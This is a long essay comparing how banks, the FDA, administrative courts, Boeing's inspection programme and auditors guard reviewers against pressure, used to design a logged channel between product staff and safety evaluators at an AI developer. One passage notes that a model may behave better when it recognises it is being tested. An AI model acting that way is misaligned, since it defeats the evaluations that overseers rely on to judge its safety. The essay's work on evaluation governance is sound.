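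The case strongly supports Cook's second claim but only weakly supports his first. A chaperone listens to bankers talking to analysts, whereas these analysts broke the rules by soliciting a client. The case also cannot show how many improper requests bankers never made because a compliance officer would have heard them. Cook runs the organisation whose rule replaced the settlement, so he is hardly neutral, but he is right that the rule covers more than 250 firms that the settlement with twelve did not.

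Rule 2241 itself is still in force, but it may soon be amended. FINRA's board discussed possible amendments to its research rules in June 2026. In October, FINRA listed a plan to "streamline" the rules among its priorities and was still gathering opinions.

### Less optimism and less information

The reforms appear to have reduced the bias they were aimed at. Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, found that optimistic ratings became rarer and more informative after the settlement and the accompanying industry rules. Analysts whose firms did business with a company were no longer more likely than others to recommend its shares, but they were still reluctant to issue pessimistic ratings. The bankers' influence seems to have survived in what analysts declined to write, where it is hardest for regulators to detect.

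However, the same study found that neutral and pessimistic ratings became more common but less informative, and that investors learned less from ratings as a whole than before. Many firms had also replaced a five-step scale with a three-step one, so analysts could no longer separate shares they loved from shares they merely liked, and rated both "buy".

The GAO's *Securities Research* reviewed the evidence in 2012 and concluded that studies generally linked the reforms to better recommendations. The two conclusions are compatible, because a rating can become more honest and less detailed at once. It is hard to know how much of either change the rules caused, because they arrived just after a stock-market crash, which would have made analysts gloomier anyway.

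Analysts later restored some of the lost detail. After the settlement, they made heavy use of a "top pick" label for their favourites among the shares they rated "buy", according to Birru, Gokkaya and colleagues in *Are Analyst “Top Picks” Informative?* The label was informative, since a portfolio of top picks beat the expected return by 17.6 per cent a year. But the researchers warn that conflicts of interest could affect which shares get it.

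Anton might respond to strict rules in a similar way. If every sentence in his finding could start a formal dispute with Ruth, he may be tempted to write only "did not pass". The chief risk officer would then miss the detail about the exposed passwords, or hear it only informally. A developer that tightens its rules on contact should check whether its evaluators' findings are getting shorter.

### Drug companies and the FDA

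Drug companies talk to the FDA for years before it decides whether to approve a drug. Most of this contact is useful. If a trial has a fatal flaw, everyone, including patients, is better off finding out before the trial starts.

The FDA sorts formal meetings into types, each with its own timetable. A Type A meeting is for a programme that has stalled, and the agency aims to hold it within 30 days of the request. Type B meetings take place at set milestones, such as before the first human trial or before the company applies for approval. Type C covers most other subjects, and the newer Type D is for one or two narrow questions. The agency can also skip the meeting and reply in writing. Otherwise, a typical meeting runs like this:

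1. The company asks for a meeting in writing and lists its questions and who will attend.
2. It sends the reviewers a package of data and arguments on those questions.
3. The reviewers discuss the package among themselves and send preliminary written answers, usually a few days before the meeting. If the answers satisfy the company, it can cancel.
4. The two sides meet and spend the time on what they still disagree about.
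5. The FDA writes the official minutes and sends them to the company within 30 days. If the company remembers the meeting differently, it can object in writing.

The third step serves the same purpose as keeping Anton's first count, because the reviewers put their judgment in writing before anyone from the company can charm them or wear them down.

A company that still disagrees can use formal dispute resolution. It first asks the reviewing division to reconsider, then appeals to the official one level up, who aims to answer within 30 days. The appeal can use only data the division already had. Any new data must go back to the original reviewers, so that the company can't win over a senior official with evidence the specialists never had the chance to examine. At an AI company, the same principle would let Ruth appeal against Anton's interpretation of the password tasks but not send new logs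 straight to the chief executive.

### Aduhelm

These procedures were not followed when the FDA reviewed Aduhelm, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials because an early analysis predicted they would fail. It then analysed a fuller set of data, in which one trial looked positive and the other didn't. STAT, a medical news outlet, reported in 2021 that a Biogen executive had met a senior FDA official informally at a conference in May 2019 to discuss reviving the drug. Biogen said it would cooperate with any inquiry into the review.

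*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval*, a December 2022 report by the staff of two House of Representatives committees, identified at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in the twelve months from July 2019. The full number is unknown because the FDA had not properly recorded all of its informal contacts. The staff found dozens more calls and emails that nobody had written up.

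The FDA and Biogen also spent months preparing a joint briefing document for the FDA's outside advisers. The committees thought it did not adequately represent the disagreement inside the agency. When asked whether the positive trial could count as the main evidence that the drug worked, ten advisers still said no and one was uncertain. The FDA approved Aduhelm in June 2021 through a faster route that accepts indirect evidence of benefit, in this case the removal of a protein from the brain. Biogen announced in 2024 that it would stop selling the drug.

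The FDA replied that it had based its decision on the science and that frequent talks with companies are part of its job. Its own review found no evidence that the contacts were inappropriate. Biogen said it stood by the integrity of its actions.

The 115 contacts are less damning than they sound, because they average about two a week and two contradictory trials probably do need a lot of discussion. The missing records are a more serious problem, and they hurt the FDA as well as its critics. Without a note of every call, the agency can only ask people to believe that its officials spent the year arguing about statistics.

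The agency had good rules for meetings that a company formally requests, but it followed them much less carefully once the two groups were working together every week and a call no longer felt like a meeting. Anton and Ruth already work together every week, so a developer that logs only scheduled meetings would miss most of what they say to each other.

The meeting system is still in force. It is based partly on an agreement between the FDA and industry that runs until September 2027, when Congress will have to renew the fees that fund it. The committees recommended that the FDA document all substantive contacts with companies.

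### Off-record contact in administrative hearings

Some US agencies hold formal hearings that resemble trials, for instance to decide whether someone loses a licence. An administrative law judge, who works for the agency, usually hears the evidence and makes the first decision, which the agency's heads can then review.

Under 5 U.S.C. 557(d), part of the Administrative Procedure Act, no interested person outside the agency may communicate off the record about the merits of a case with anyone likely to be involved in deciding it. The people deciding may not start such a conversation either. The ban starts no later than the notice of the hearing, and earlier for someone who knows the notice is coming. Interested persons may still ask when a decision will be ready, so Ruth could ask Anton whether he would finish by Friday.

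In a lawful contact, the party files its argument, the other side gets a copy, and both speak at the hearing. If a company's lobbyist unlawfully telephones the judge to tell her that the main witness is a liar, the statute requires her to put a memorandum of what he said on the public record, along with anything she replied. If he writes to her instead, she must publish the letter. The other side can then read the accusation and answer it. If a party broke the rule knowingly, the judge can order it to show why it shouldn't lose the case as a result.

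The duty to disclose falls on the listener, which makes sense because the lobbyist has good reason to keep quiet. But embarrassment may tempt the listener to keep quiet too, so the system depends on her honesty. In 1981 the Federal Labor Relations Authority was deciding whether to strip the air traffic controllers' union of its legal status after an illegal strike. Albert Shanker, the president of a teachers' union, had dinner with a member of the authority and urged him not to punish the controllers' union so severely. In *PATCO v. FLRA* (1982), a federal appeals court called the approach improper but let the authority's decision stand. The controllers' union had lost despite Shanker's efforts, so a new hearing would have rewarded the side he was trying to help.

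That result was probably fair, but it shows that the rule does little about a contact that fails, and someone in Shanker's position mainly risks embarrassment.

A later case arose after a committee of senior officials voted to allow some timber sales despite the danger to the northern spotted owl. Environmental groups alleged that the White House had summoned members of the committee and pressed them to vote that way. The government argued that the ban did not cover the President, but in *Portland Audubon Society v. Endangered Species Committee* (1993), another appeals court held that it covered both the President and his staff. The court didn't decide whether the alleged meetings had happened.

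### Prosecutor and judge in one agency

The ban in 557(d) deals with outsiders. But the agency itself often brings the case, so the prosecutor and the judge may work in the same building for the same employer. A different provision, 5 U.S.C. 554(d), separates their functions:

- The judge may not work under the supervision or direction of anyone who investigates or prosecutes for the agency.
- She may not consult anyone privately about a disputed fact. All the parties must have notice and a chance to take part.
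- Staff who investigated or prosecuted a case may not help to decide it, or a factually related one. They can take part only as witnesses or as counsel in public proceedings.

Other rules protect the judge's career. Her agency may not rate her performance or give her a bonus, and it can dismiss her only if a separate board finds good cause after a hearing.

An agency that employs both the prosecutor and the judge is the closest parallel to an AI developer. Banks also employ both bankers and research analysts, but Rule 2241 tries to keep the bankers' opinions out of the research altogether. An agency's prosecutor is supposed to persuade the judge, but he must do it in the hearing, where the other side can answer, and not in private. Ruth and Anton need much the same arrangement, because her point about the passwords may be correct and he should hear it. The separation also lasts only for the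 case, so a prosecutor may advise the agency's leaders on a matter he never worked on. Similarly, Ruth could work with Anton on next year's test tools while staying out of his finding on her own model.

Section 554(d) has exceptions that weaken the parallel. It doesn't apply to an agency's heads, who may vote to bring a case and later vote on the result. A chief executive who wants the launch and also makes the release decision is in a similar position, and a rule with the same exception would still let her decide.

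Section 554(d) also does not apply to applications for a first licence, which is awkward because releasing a new model is more like applying for a first licence than being prosecuted. Congress saw these applications as closer to making policy than to accusing anyone, and wanted officials to be able to consult all of the agency's experts. An AI developer could make the same argument, since the engineers who know a model best may also be the ones who want it released. That is a good reason to let them give evidence, but they can do so in writing, with Anton's colleagues able to reply.

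Both provisions are still law, but the judges' protections against dismissal are less secure. In February 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it considered their multiple layers of protection unconstitutional and would no longer defend them in court. If the judges lose that protection, prosecutors still won't be allowed to lobby them in private, but they may not need to if a judge knows that the agency's head can fire her for ruling against them.

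### Who employs the reviewer

In all of these systems, the interested party can make its case to the reviewer, and someone besides the reviewer is supposed to know what was said. The systems differ in who that is and in whether the advocate's employer also pays the reviewer.

| Contact | Same employer? | Who else should learn of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Banker to analyst | Yes | A chaperone under the settlement; now whoever the firm chooses |
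| Drug company to FDA reviewer | No | Other FDA staff, through the minutes |
| Outside party to administrative judge | No | The opposing party and the public |
| Agency prosecutor to administrative judge | Yes | The opposing party and the public |

Biogen could not cut an FDA reviewer's salary or pass her over for promotion, so the FDA's meeting rules cover questions, briefing packages and minutes and don't need to protect the reviewer's job from the company. The rules for banks and agencies also have to cover pay, supervision and retaliation, because a banker or prosecutor might be friends with the person who decides the reviewer's bonus. If an AI developer copied only the FDA's practice of keeping minutes, it would have a record of its meetings, but people who wanted the launch would still decide its evaluators' promotions.

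Separate employment is not enough either, because familiarity with a company can do some of the same harm as being on its payroll. The FDA staff who reviewed Aduhelm had secure jobs outside the company, but they still failed to keep proper records after months of working closely with it.

Anton's company also has no one paid to oppose Ruth. In a hearing, the other party wants to win, so it reads the judge's memorandum about the lobbyist's call and will complain if something looks wrong. If no one is paid to read the log of Ruth's messages, it will be useful mainly to investigators after an accident. The House committees could demand documents from the FDA and Biogen, and FINRA can examine a bank's old drafts. But when an AI developer writes a rule for itself, its own management is the first enforcer, and that may include the person who contacted the evaluators.

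## How do other fields punish pressure on reviewers?

An AI company's managers may be reluctant to punish a colleague for pressuring an evaluator. Rating agencies, aircraft makers and listed companies have less choice, because US law forbids some kinds of pressure on credit analysts, aircraft inspectors and auditors, and regulators can fine those responsible. US brokerage firms also have to keep their staff's business messages, and the SEC can fine a firm for missing messages even if they contained nothing improper.

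### Five days at a rating agency

Under the SEC's Rule 17g-5(c)(8), a credit rating agency may not issue or maintain a rating if anyone who helps determine it also helps sell the agency's services or is influenced by sales considerations. The rule binds the agency rather than the individual salesperson.

In November 2022 the SEC penalised S&P Global Ratings under this rule over a bond backed by large home loans. S&P settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. *In the Matter of S&P Global Ratings* (2022) sets out those findings almost hour by hour.

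The bond's issuer had hired S&P in July 2017. S&P hadn't rated a bond of this type for more than two years, and one of its commercial employees called the job a "big win". For the top rating, AAA, S&P's written criteria required a minimum cushion against losses late in the bond's life. An analyst made a mistake in the calculation, so S&P told the issuer that a cushion of 0.60 per cent was enough. The deal offered 0.65. Then, in August:

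- Friday 4 August: The analysts find the mistake. The deal needs 0.75 per cent, so it is a tenth of a percentage point short. The issuer threatens to drop S&P from this deal and later ones. Commercial staff email the analysts that 92 per cent of the offering is already sold and that the issuer must decide by the next day whether to go ahead without S&P. A compliance officer deletes a sentence about "major ramifications" for S&P's business before forwarding the email, but another compliance officer later sends the analysts the full version. The two teams speak by phone at about 10 p.m.
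- The weekend: The issuer has urged the analysts to consider a trigger in the deal that changes the order of payments and might make up the shortfall. An analyst asks a specialist in S&P's criteria how to treat it. A commercial employee emails the same specialist to stress the importance of a quick answer.
- Monday 7 August: The analysts use their judgement, as the specialist said they could, and tell the issuer in writing that the bond can have its AAA. The two teams hold another call.
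- Tuesday 8 August: S&P staff decide that the analysts may have misunderstood the specialist, and an analyst withdraws the assurance. The issuer threatens to sue. That evening an analyst tells a commercial employee by phone that the team will work through the night. S&P's chief credit officer asks whether the analysts have run a scenario "to find" the missing amount.
- Wednesday 9 August: The issuer plans to price the bond at 4 p.m. Commercial staff email the analysts to ask them to update the issuer, mentioning the sensitivity of a live transaction. A compliance officer deletes that remark, and again a colleague sends the analysts the full text. The analysts conclude that the trigger fills the gap, and a committee unanimously approves the AAA rating shortly before pricing.

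The SEC concluded that the commercial staff had tried to pressure the analysts through the content, urgency, number and timing of their messages. It did not accuse them of lying to the analysts or threatening them, and compliance staff had chaperoned every contact between the two teams.

The SEC reasoned that the commercial staff had pressed so hard that they became participants in the rating, and the rule bars participants from selling the agency's services or being influenced by sales considerations. S&P broke the rule by issuing the rating despite this. The SEC therefore didn't have to show that any analyst had given way, and it stated that an attempt to influence a rating breaches the rule even if it has no effect. It called the breach wilful, which here means only that the people responsible knew what they were doing, not that they knew it was against the rules.

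This mattered because the rating may have been right. S&P's internal risk reviewers disagreed with the analysts' judgement. The analysts had assumed that a moderately bad economy was likely when deciding whether the trigger would work, but a milder one when estimating losses. Yet the reviewers found that nobody had misapplied S&P's criteria. A second committee, with new members, heard both sides and approved the rating unanimously. If the SEC had needed to prove that the rating was false, S&P would have had a good defence.

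S&P paid $2.5 million, accepted a formal censure, and agreed to improve its policies and withdraw the ratings. It had investigated the matter itself, reported it to the SEC and helped arrange interviews with witnesses. The SEC considered S&P's cooperation and reforms when it accepted the settlement, but didn't say how much they reduced the penalty. S&P Global (2022) said that the case concerned a single transaction and that the company was pleased to have concluded it.

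S&P has since banned commercial staff from discussing a new rating with analysts from the start of the analysis until the rating's release, except in chaperoned conversations with certain senior analytical managers. In the 2017 case, such a ban would have kept little useful information from the analysts, because the argument about the trigger came from the issuer and the commercial staff mostly added urgency. Ruth, however, wants the launch and also knows about the exposed passwords, so the same ban would keep evidence from Anton unless someone else passed it on.

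The SEC's standard is also vague. One email about the issuer's deadline would probably have been acceptable, but the SEC didn't specify how many would be too many, so a cautious employee may say nothing.

Earlier in 2022 the SEC had brought a case under the same rule against a smaller agency, Egan-Jones. According to Bond Case Briefs' *Ratings Firm Egan-Jones Sanctioned by SEC* (2022), the firm agreed to keep its chief executive, Mr Egan, from developing or approving any rating. That may be a more useful remedy than a fine for a senior person with an interest in sales, because it removes the opportunity to interfere again.

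### Boeing's in-house inspectors

Anton's position is most like that of the Boeing employees who inspect aircraft and issue airworthiness certificates on behalf of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA allows this under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Boeing pays these inspectors, and their colleagues are responsible for delivering the aircraft.

In August 2020 the FAA proposed two penalties against Boeing, totalling $1.25 million, over its plant in South Carolina (FAA, 2020). For the larger, $1,066,655, the FAA alleged that employees in two inspection units had reported for about 20 months to managers who did not hold approved positions in the inspection programme, and that managers from outside the programme had put undue pressure on inspectors or interfered with their work. The smaller, $184,522, covered alleged pressure or interference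 during the inspection of a single Boeing 787, as well as lapses in quality control.

The FAA found that in both cases the inspectors had made sure the aircraft were safe before certifying them. So here too, the regulator acted against attempts that had apparently failed. The following February, the FAA (2021) announced that Boeing had agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle the two cases, along with $5.4 million it owed for missing targets in an older agreement. Boeing said the outcome "fairly resolves" the cases and took account of its continuing improvements, according to Insurance Journal (2021).

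In December 2020, too late for those cases, Congress made interference with these inspectors an offence in its own right. The ban is in 49 U.S.C. 44742, the U.S. Code's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members*. It applies to supervisory employees of companies that make large passenger or cargo aircraft and take part in the programme. The law defines interference in two ways:

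- "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", for example threatening, harassing or berating an inspector, if a reasonable person would think the aim was to sway the inspector's work improperly; or
- the presence of other duties or activities that conflict with the inspector's work for the FAA.

The first part is hard to meet. If a vice-president shouted at Anton and threatened to sack him, that would surely qualify. Saying that people will remember who held up the launch might not be blatant enough, and S&P's polite, repeated emails probably wouldn't be either. But investigators don't have to establish what the speaker actually intended, because the test is what a reasonable person would conclude about that intention.

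The second part can apply even if nobody says anything. If a supervisor gave an inspector delivery targets, the FAA could find the conflict in the inspector's job description. The agency had used similar reasoning in 2020 when it objected to Boeing's reporting lines. An AI developer could check for such conflicts before an evaluation starts, but it can find a threat only after someone has made it.

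An inspector must promptly report interference to an office designated by the company. That office must investigate, then send the FAA the report, its findings, and a description of any action the company took. The company investigates first, but management can't lawfully keep a complaint from the FAA.

A supervisor who interferes faces a personal fine of up to $1,875 for each violation, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Inflation adjustments of civil monetary penalties*. The same table allows a fine of up to $1,212,278 when a manufacturer knowingly presents a defective aircraft for its first certificate. A company can afford a larger fine than an individual, and the FAA can also use its other powers against the company. Still, a $1,875 fine would deter few managers who have an aircraft to deliver.

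### The 737 MAX that an inspector wouldn't pass

In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3,139,319 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024, including some connected with the panel that blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight (FAA, 2025). The FAA also found that a Boeing employee from outside the inspection programme had pressed an inspector to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, even though the inspector had already determined that the aircraft did not comply with the standards.

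This is the public case closest to what Ruth might do to Anton in the last days before a launch. It is weaker evidence about the new offence, because the FAA announced no separate penalty for the pressure and did not mention the 2020 ban. The ban might not apply, since it covers only supervisors and the announcement described the person only as an employee. If he wasn't a supervisor, Congress left a gap that any rule for product managers should avoid.

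Boeing said it was reviewing the proposal and had introduced a safety and quality plan the year before under FAA oversight (Michigan Public, 2025). It paid the full amount in January 2026, but the public didn't find out until September, when the FAA and Boeing confirmed the payment to Reuters (*Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations*, Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg, 2026).

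Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had investigated Boeing's safety record, called the fine inadequate because the company could easily absorb it as a cost of doing business. The FAA answered that it had used the maximum penalty the law allowed, though a legal maximum can still be inadequate.

Other measures probably hurt Boeing more. After the Alaska Airlines accident, the FAA limited 737 MAX production to 38 aircraft a month until October 2025. In July 2026 it gave Boeing back the authority to certify the 737 MAX and the 787, according to Infobae's *Boeing pagó una multa de USD 3,1 millones por fallas de seguridad* (2026). A manufacturer without that authority has to wait for the FAA to certify its aircraft, which threatens the delivery schedule that the pressure was meant to protect. But pressure on an inspector wasn't the reason for the production limit, so Boeing's experience doesn't show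 whether such a measure would deter that pressure.

### Coercing and misleading auditors

After a series of accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Section 303 forbids a company's officers and directors, and anyone acting under their direction, from fraudulently influencing, coercing, manipulating or misleading an outside auditor to make the company's accounts materially misleading. The SEC implemented this through Rule 13b2-2(b), which it explained in *Improper Influence on Conduct of Audits* (2003).

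The SEC's rule requires less fault than Section 303 appears to. In Section 303, Congress required that the person act "for the purpose of" making the accounts misleading. Under the SEC's rule, he need only have known, or should have known, that his action could make them misleading if it succeeded, which is a negligence standard. The SEC gave the example of an officer who forces an auditor to skip a check because he has been stealing from the company. He might escape liability under Section 303's wording because his purpose is to hide the theft, not to mislead investors.

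The SEC's examples of improper influence include offering the auditor a future job, threatening to cancel the firm's contract, trying to have an objecting partner removed from the audit, and supplying a misleading legal analysis. Some commenters on the draft wanted to add undue time pressure, and the SEC agreed that it could count in some circumstances. An AI version of this rule might well apply if an executive wrongly told an outside evaluator that the lawyers had exempted a model from testing, or gave her two days for ten days' work. It would also cover failed attempts.

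"Acting under the direction" of an executive also covers people the executive doesn't supervise. These can include a customer who sends the auditor a false confirmation, or a lawyer who presses the auditor to limit the scope of the audit. A chief executive therefore can't avoid the rule by having someone else pressure or mislead the auditor.

Some commenters worried that companies would become afraid to talk to their auditors. The SEC replied that it did not intend to punish honest, reasonable mistakes or people who "actively debate accounting or auditing issues". Most of the forbidden conduct was already illegal. The SEC did expect that some companies might bring senior managers or lawyers into more of these conversations.

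The audit rule doesn't protect internal auditors, because the SEC read Section 303 as protecting the independent audit, so an exact copy wouldn't protect Anton. It also covers only pressure that could make the accounts misleading. Suppose Ruth threatens Anton's job unless he repairs the three broken tasks, and he should repair them. By the logic of the audit rule, she has committed no offence, because the finding would be accurate. The credit-rating rule makes more sense here, because Anton would still learn to obey threats even if this one led to a correct finding.

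Executives may deceive an auditor without threatening anyone, as in the SEC's case over Kubient, an advertising technology company. According to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from SEC Fraud Charges*, the SEC alleged that the chief executive had an employee create "sample" reports on the work of a company product. The finance chief noticed that the amount of data in the reports didn't match the company's invoices. The finance chief then allegedly changed the numbers on the chief executive's instructions and emailed the reports to the auditor. An auditor who compared the reports with the invoices would have found that they agreed.

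A case from October 2024 suggests that charges over faulty records are easier to settle than charges of lying to auditors. A furniture retailer agreed to pay $1.5 million, without admitting or denying the allegations, over how it had recorded shipping costs. The charges against the company concerned matters such as its records and internal controls, according to Mondaq's *SEC Enforcement in Financial Reporting and Disclosure*. The SEC took two former executives to court on charges that included lying to the auditors. This is only one case, but faulty records are harder to dispute than what an executive knew when he spoke to an auditor.

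Only the SEC can enforce Rule 13b2-2(b), because investors have no right to sue under it. A separate law requires an auditor who discovers a breach to treat it as an illegal act, so she can't ignore it to please the client.

### Fines for missing messages

Brokerage firms and investment advisers must keep certain business communications. In the SEC's best-known recordkeeping cases, many of their staff had been using WhatsApp and similar services that their employers didn't record. Regulators call these messages off-channel communications, a term that here covers ordinary business conversations as well as attempts to influence someone. The cases didn't depend on whether anyone had attempted to influence someone.

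The SEC has brought 95 such recordkeeping actions since October 2021 and imposed $2.3 billion in penalties, according to SEC figures in King & Spalding's *SEC Enforcement Under the Current Administration*. In 2024 Raymond James agreed to pay $50 million and RBC Capital Markets $45 million. The average penalty was about $24 million per action, nearly ten times what S&P paid for actual pressure on its analysts. The comparison is rough, because the S&P case covered five days' work on one bond, while a recordkeeping case could involve many employees' messages.

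Firms that reported themselves paid less. In one group of more than two dozen firms, the three that had done so received much smaller penalties, according to A-Team Insight. A-Team Insight's later article, *SEC Penalizes Twelve Firms for Recordkeeping Lapses, Totalling $63 Million in Fines*, describes the same leniency towards one of twelve firms. These discounts are easier to see than S&P's because firms in the same group faced similar charges.

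Regulators argued that such messages often cannot be recovered, which can obstruct investigations into more serious misconduct. According to Financial Planning's *SEC finds little to celebrate in record $18B penalty haul*, critics replied that firms were paying tens or hundreds of millions of dollars in cases that alleged no direct harm to investors.

The SEC's current leadership has sided with the critics. In a press release on 7 April 2026, the SEC said the cases had misallocated resources, identified no direct harm and produced no benefit for investors. Troutman Pepper Locke's *SEC FY 2025 Enforcement Results Reveal Changing Priorities* (2026) describes a broader shift in the SEC's focus from the number of cases to fraud and harm to investors. In May the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, called the campaign "exactly how regulators should not act", according to The Bond Buyer's *SEC's Atkins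 criticizes off-channel comms enforcement* (2026).

Firms that have already paid have gained little from this change of mind. Several asked the SEC to soften their settlements to match the better terms later firms received, but by the end of 2025 the agency had refused, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025).

The lack of proven harm is weaker evidence than the SEC's leaders suggest, because nobody can tell whether a message that can't be recovered harmed an investor. The campaign may also have achieved its aim. Law360's *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* argues that it pushed firms to keep better records. But better records were only a means of catching misconduct, and it is fair to ask why a firm should pay so much more for poor recordkeeping than S&P paid for misconduct.

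### Influence offences and recording offences

The four sets of rules differ in what an investigator has to prove, and about whom.

| Rule | State of mind | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|
| Credit ratings: Rule 17g-5(c)(8) | Knowing what one is doing, but not that it breaks a rule | The agency |
| Aircraft: 49 U.S.C. 44742 | For threats and similar behaviour, an apparent intention to influence improperly | The supervisor |
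| Audit: Rule 13b2-2(b) | Knew or should have known that the accounts could become misleading | Officers, directors and people they direct |
| Private messages: recordkeeping rules | No improper purpose needed | Mainly the firm |

To prove improper influence, an investigator has to establish what someone said and persuade others that it went too far. The S&P case took more than five years from the messages to the penalty, even though S&P reported itself and had kept the emails. A recording offence is easier to prove because the investigator has to find a business message on an employee's phone and show that it is missing from the firm's archive, and the meaning of the message hardly matters.

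Suppose that commercial staff at an AI developer have 200 unlogged conversations with evaluators in a year, and ten of them involve pressure. Investigators can prove pressure in only two of the ten, because the others were ambiguous or left no trace. They can prove that 100 of the 200 conversations were unlogged, including five of the ten that involved pressure.

A ban on pressure alone would catch two people, both of whom had applied it. A ban on unlogged contact would catch 100, of whom five had applied pressure and 95 had only asked a question in the corridor or forgotten to write something down. Whether that is acceptable depends on the penalty. Making a late entry in the log would take each of the 95 a few minutes. If all 100 lost their bonuses instead, commercial staff would soon stop talking to evaluators, and Ruth might never mention the passwords.

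If a developer punished only proven pressure, anyone who intended to threaten Anton would do it by phone or in the lift, since their best defence would be to leave no record. A penalty for unlogged contact removes part of that advantage. It also makes the more serious offence of pressure easier to prove, as the S&P case illustrates. The SEC could quote the commercial staff's emails, including sentences that compliance officers had tried to delete. If the same people had used private phones, the SEC might have had little more evidence than a rating that rested on an odd assumption about the economy.

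Records of conversations don't help much when the pressure comes from a reviewer's reporting line rather than from a message. The South Carolina inspectors could have logged every conversation and still reported to managers the FAA had not approved. That part of the case depended on who reported to whom at Boeing, which was easier to establish than a threat and didn't require the FAA to penalise anyone for harmless talk.

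## How could a recorded channel work inside an AI developer?

No AI developer is known to have published rules on how commercial staff may argue with its evaluators, so Ruth and Anton's company has to design its own. The channel described here combines proposals for AI companies with rules from other fields. No company is known to have tried these parts together, and some may take more effort than they are worth.

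The roles come from the Three Lines Model, which most listed companies use to divide responsibility for risk. People who build and sell the product manage its risks day to day. Specialists help, monitor and challenge them. Internal auditors check whether this works and report to the board. Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that companies building the most advanced models need internal auditors too. In the invented company, Ruth builds and sells the product, Anton and the chief risk officer monitor and challenge her, and a new internal auditor, Nadia, checks all of them.

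### Fixing the test before the results

Anton writes a test plan, and the chief risk officer signs it before any testing begins. The plan lists the 40 tasks, the time allowed for each, the number of runs and the 10 per cent limit. It also requires the team to repair any broken task and run it once more, rather than delete it.

OpenAI already chooses some test scores in advance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), another version of the twelve-company comparison, recommends going further by pairing each threshold with a response. If a model reaches a certain level of ability, its safeguards must reach a matching level of effectiveness, and if they can't, the company pauses.

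Ruth should comment on the plan, because her knowledge of the product can improve the test before anyone knows the result. The contact log therefore opens on the day Anton starts drafting the plan. Ruth gets ten practice tasks but not the real ones. Schuett mentions that some developers have a separate team test a model with prompts that the people developing it can't see, which makes it harder for them to prepare the model for the test.

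The plan also has to cover the decisions that caused trouble at OpenAI, such as whether a review applies, how many working days it gets and how staff monitor the model during the tests. If someone claims that the lawyers have exempted a model, a lawyer has to record the exemption herself. This would have made the disagreement over what OpenAI's legal department had said about GPT-4 Turbo much less likely.

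Anton may need to change the plan later, and each change needs a date and a reason. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened their published commitments without clearly justifying it. They point out that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adjustment from a retreat unless the company keeps a log of changes. Nadia would have the same difficulty with an altered test plan.

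The channel should open before the company's own staff start using the model. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to outsiders. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a board and a team specifically to oversee internal use. If evaluators get involved only before the public launch, Ruth can tell Anton that 500 colleagues have used the model for months without trouble. He may find that argument hard to resist, even though none of those colleagues was trying to misuse the model, for example to break into a hospital's computers.

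### A first finding before anyone argues

When the tests end, Anton writes a first finding and files it before Ruth sees any results. In it, he reports that the model completed 7 of 40 break-ins, or 17.5 per cent, and lists any doubts he already has. Nadia keeps a copy.

Reviewers at the US drug regulator do something similar when they send a company their preliminary answers before a meeting. Nadia can also compare the first finding with the final one, as researchers compared the software's answers with the final ratings for CDOs.

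Once Anton has written a first finding, he may defend it out of pride. So if Ruth disputes his score on a task, a colleague who doesn't know that score should score the task again. The engineers who repeated pollution readings in Gujarat had a similar role.

### Ruth's case in writing

Ruth then gets the logs for all 40 tasks and has until the end of the day to respond. Once she has the logs, engineers could train the next model on the tasks, so Anton can't reuse them and needs a budget for new ones.

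Her submission explains what she thinks is wrong, gives her evidence and asks for a specific change. It also lists every test run her team has made, because a reported pass means little if the team can leave out the failures.

The format comes from the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the idea that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any training run of this kind on a frontier model. It admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is still an aspiration.

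According to Stelling and colleagues, an AI safety case is typically an argument that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that it is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. Ruth should state which of these she is arguing, because each needs different evidence. Her complaint about the passwords concerns ability, so Anton can test it by repairing the tasks. If she argues that a new identity check would keep criminals out, someone has to try to get past it. If she argues that the model would never attempt a real break-in, Anton should be harder to convince, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

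A safety case written by someone who wants the launch will probably still be one-sided, so the company asks another employee, Leila, to write the case against the launch from the same data and by the same deadline. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* lists a related idea among OpenAI's guidelines for training, which is to record dissents as "pre-mortems", where people imagine that a project has failed and explain why.

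### The meeting and the written answer

Ruth, Leila and Anton meet the next day. Someone from the company secretary's office takes notes. That office serves the board, and the note-taker works for neither the product team nor the evaluation team. Schuett suggests that internal auditors could oversee discussions of test results and challenge biased interpretations, so Nadia can sit in. But she shouldn't take the minutes, because she may later have to judge whether they are accurate.

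Afterwards Anton gets ten minutes alone with the chief risk officer. The idea for this meeting comes from the settlement with the investment banks, which let analysts speak to a committee without the bankers present.

Anton then answers each point in writing. He agrees with Ruth about the passwords, and his team checks all 40 tasks for faults. It confirms the three faulty tasks Ruth raised and two that Leila raised, in which a tool crashed and the model failed. The team repairs all five and runs each once. The model now fails the three password tasks but completes one of the two that had crashed, so the count is 5 of 40, or 12.5 per cent.

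Everything Ruth told Anton was true, but if he had repaired only the tasks she complained about, the count would have been 4 of 40, or 10 per cent, and the model would have passed.

The final finding shows each change, much as brokerage firms must keep an analyst's earlier drafts:

| Old text | New text | Reason |
|---|---|---|
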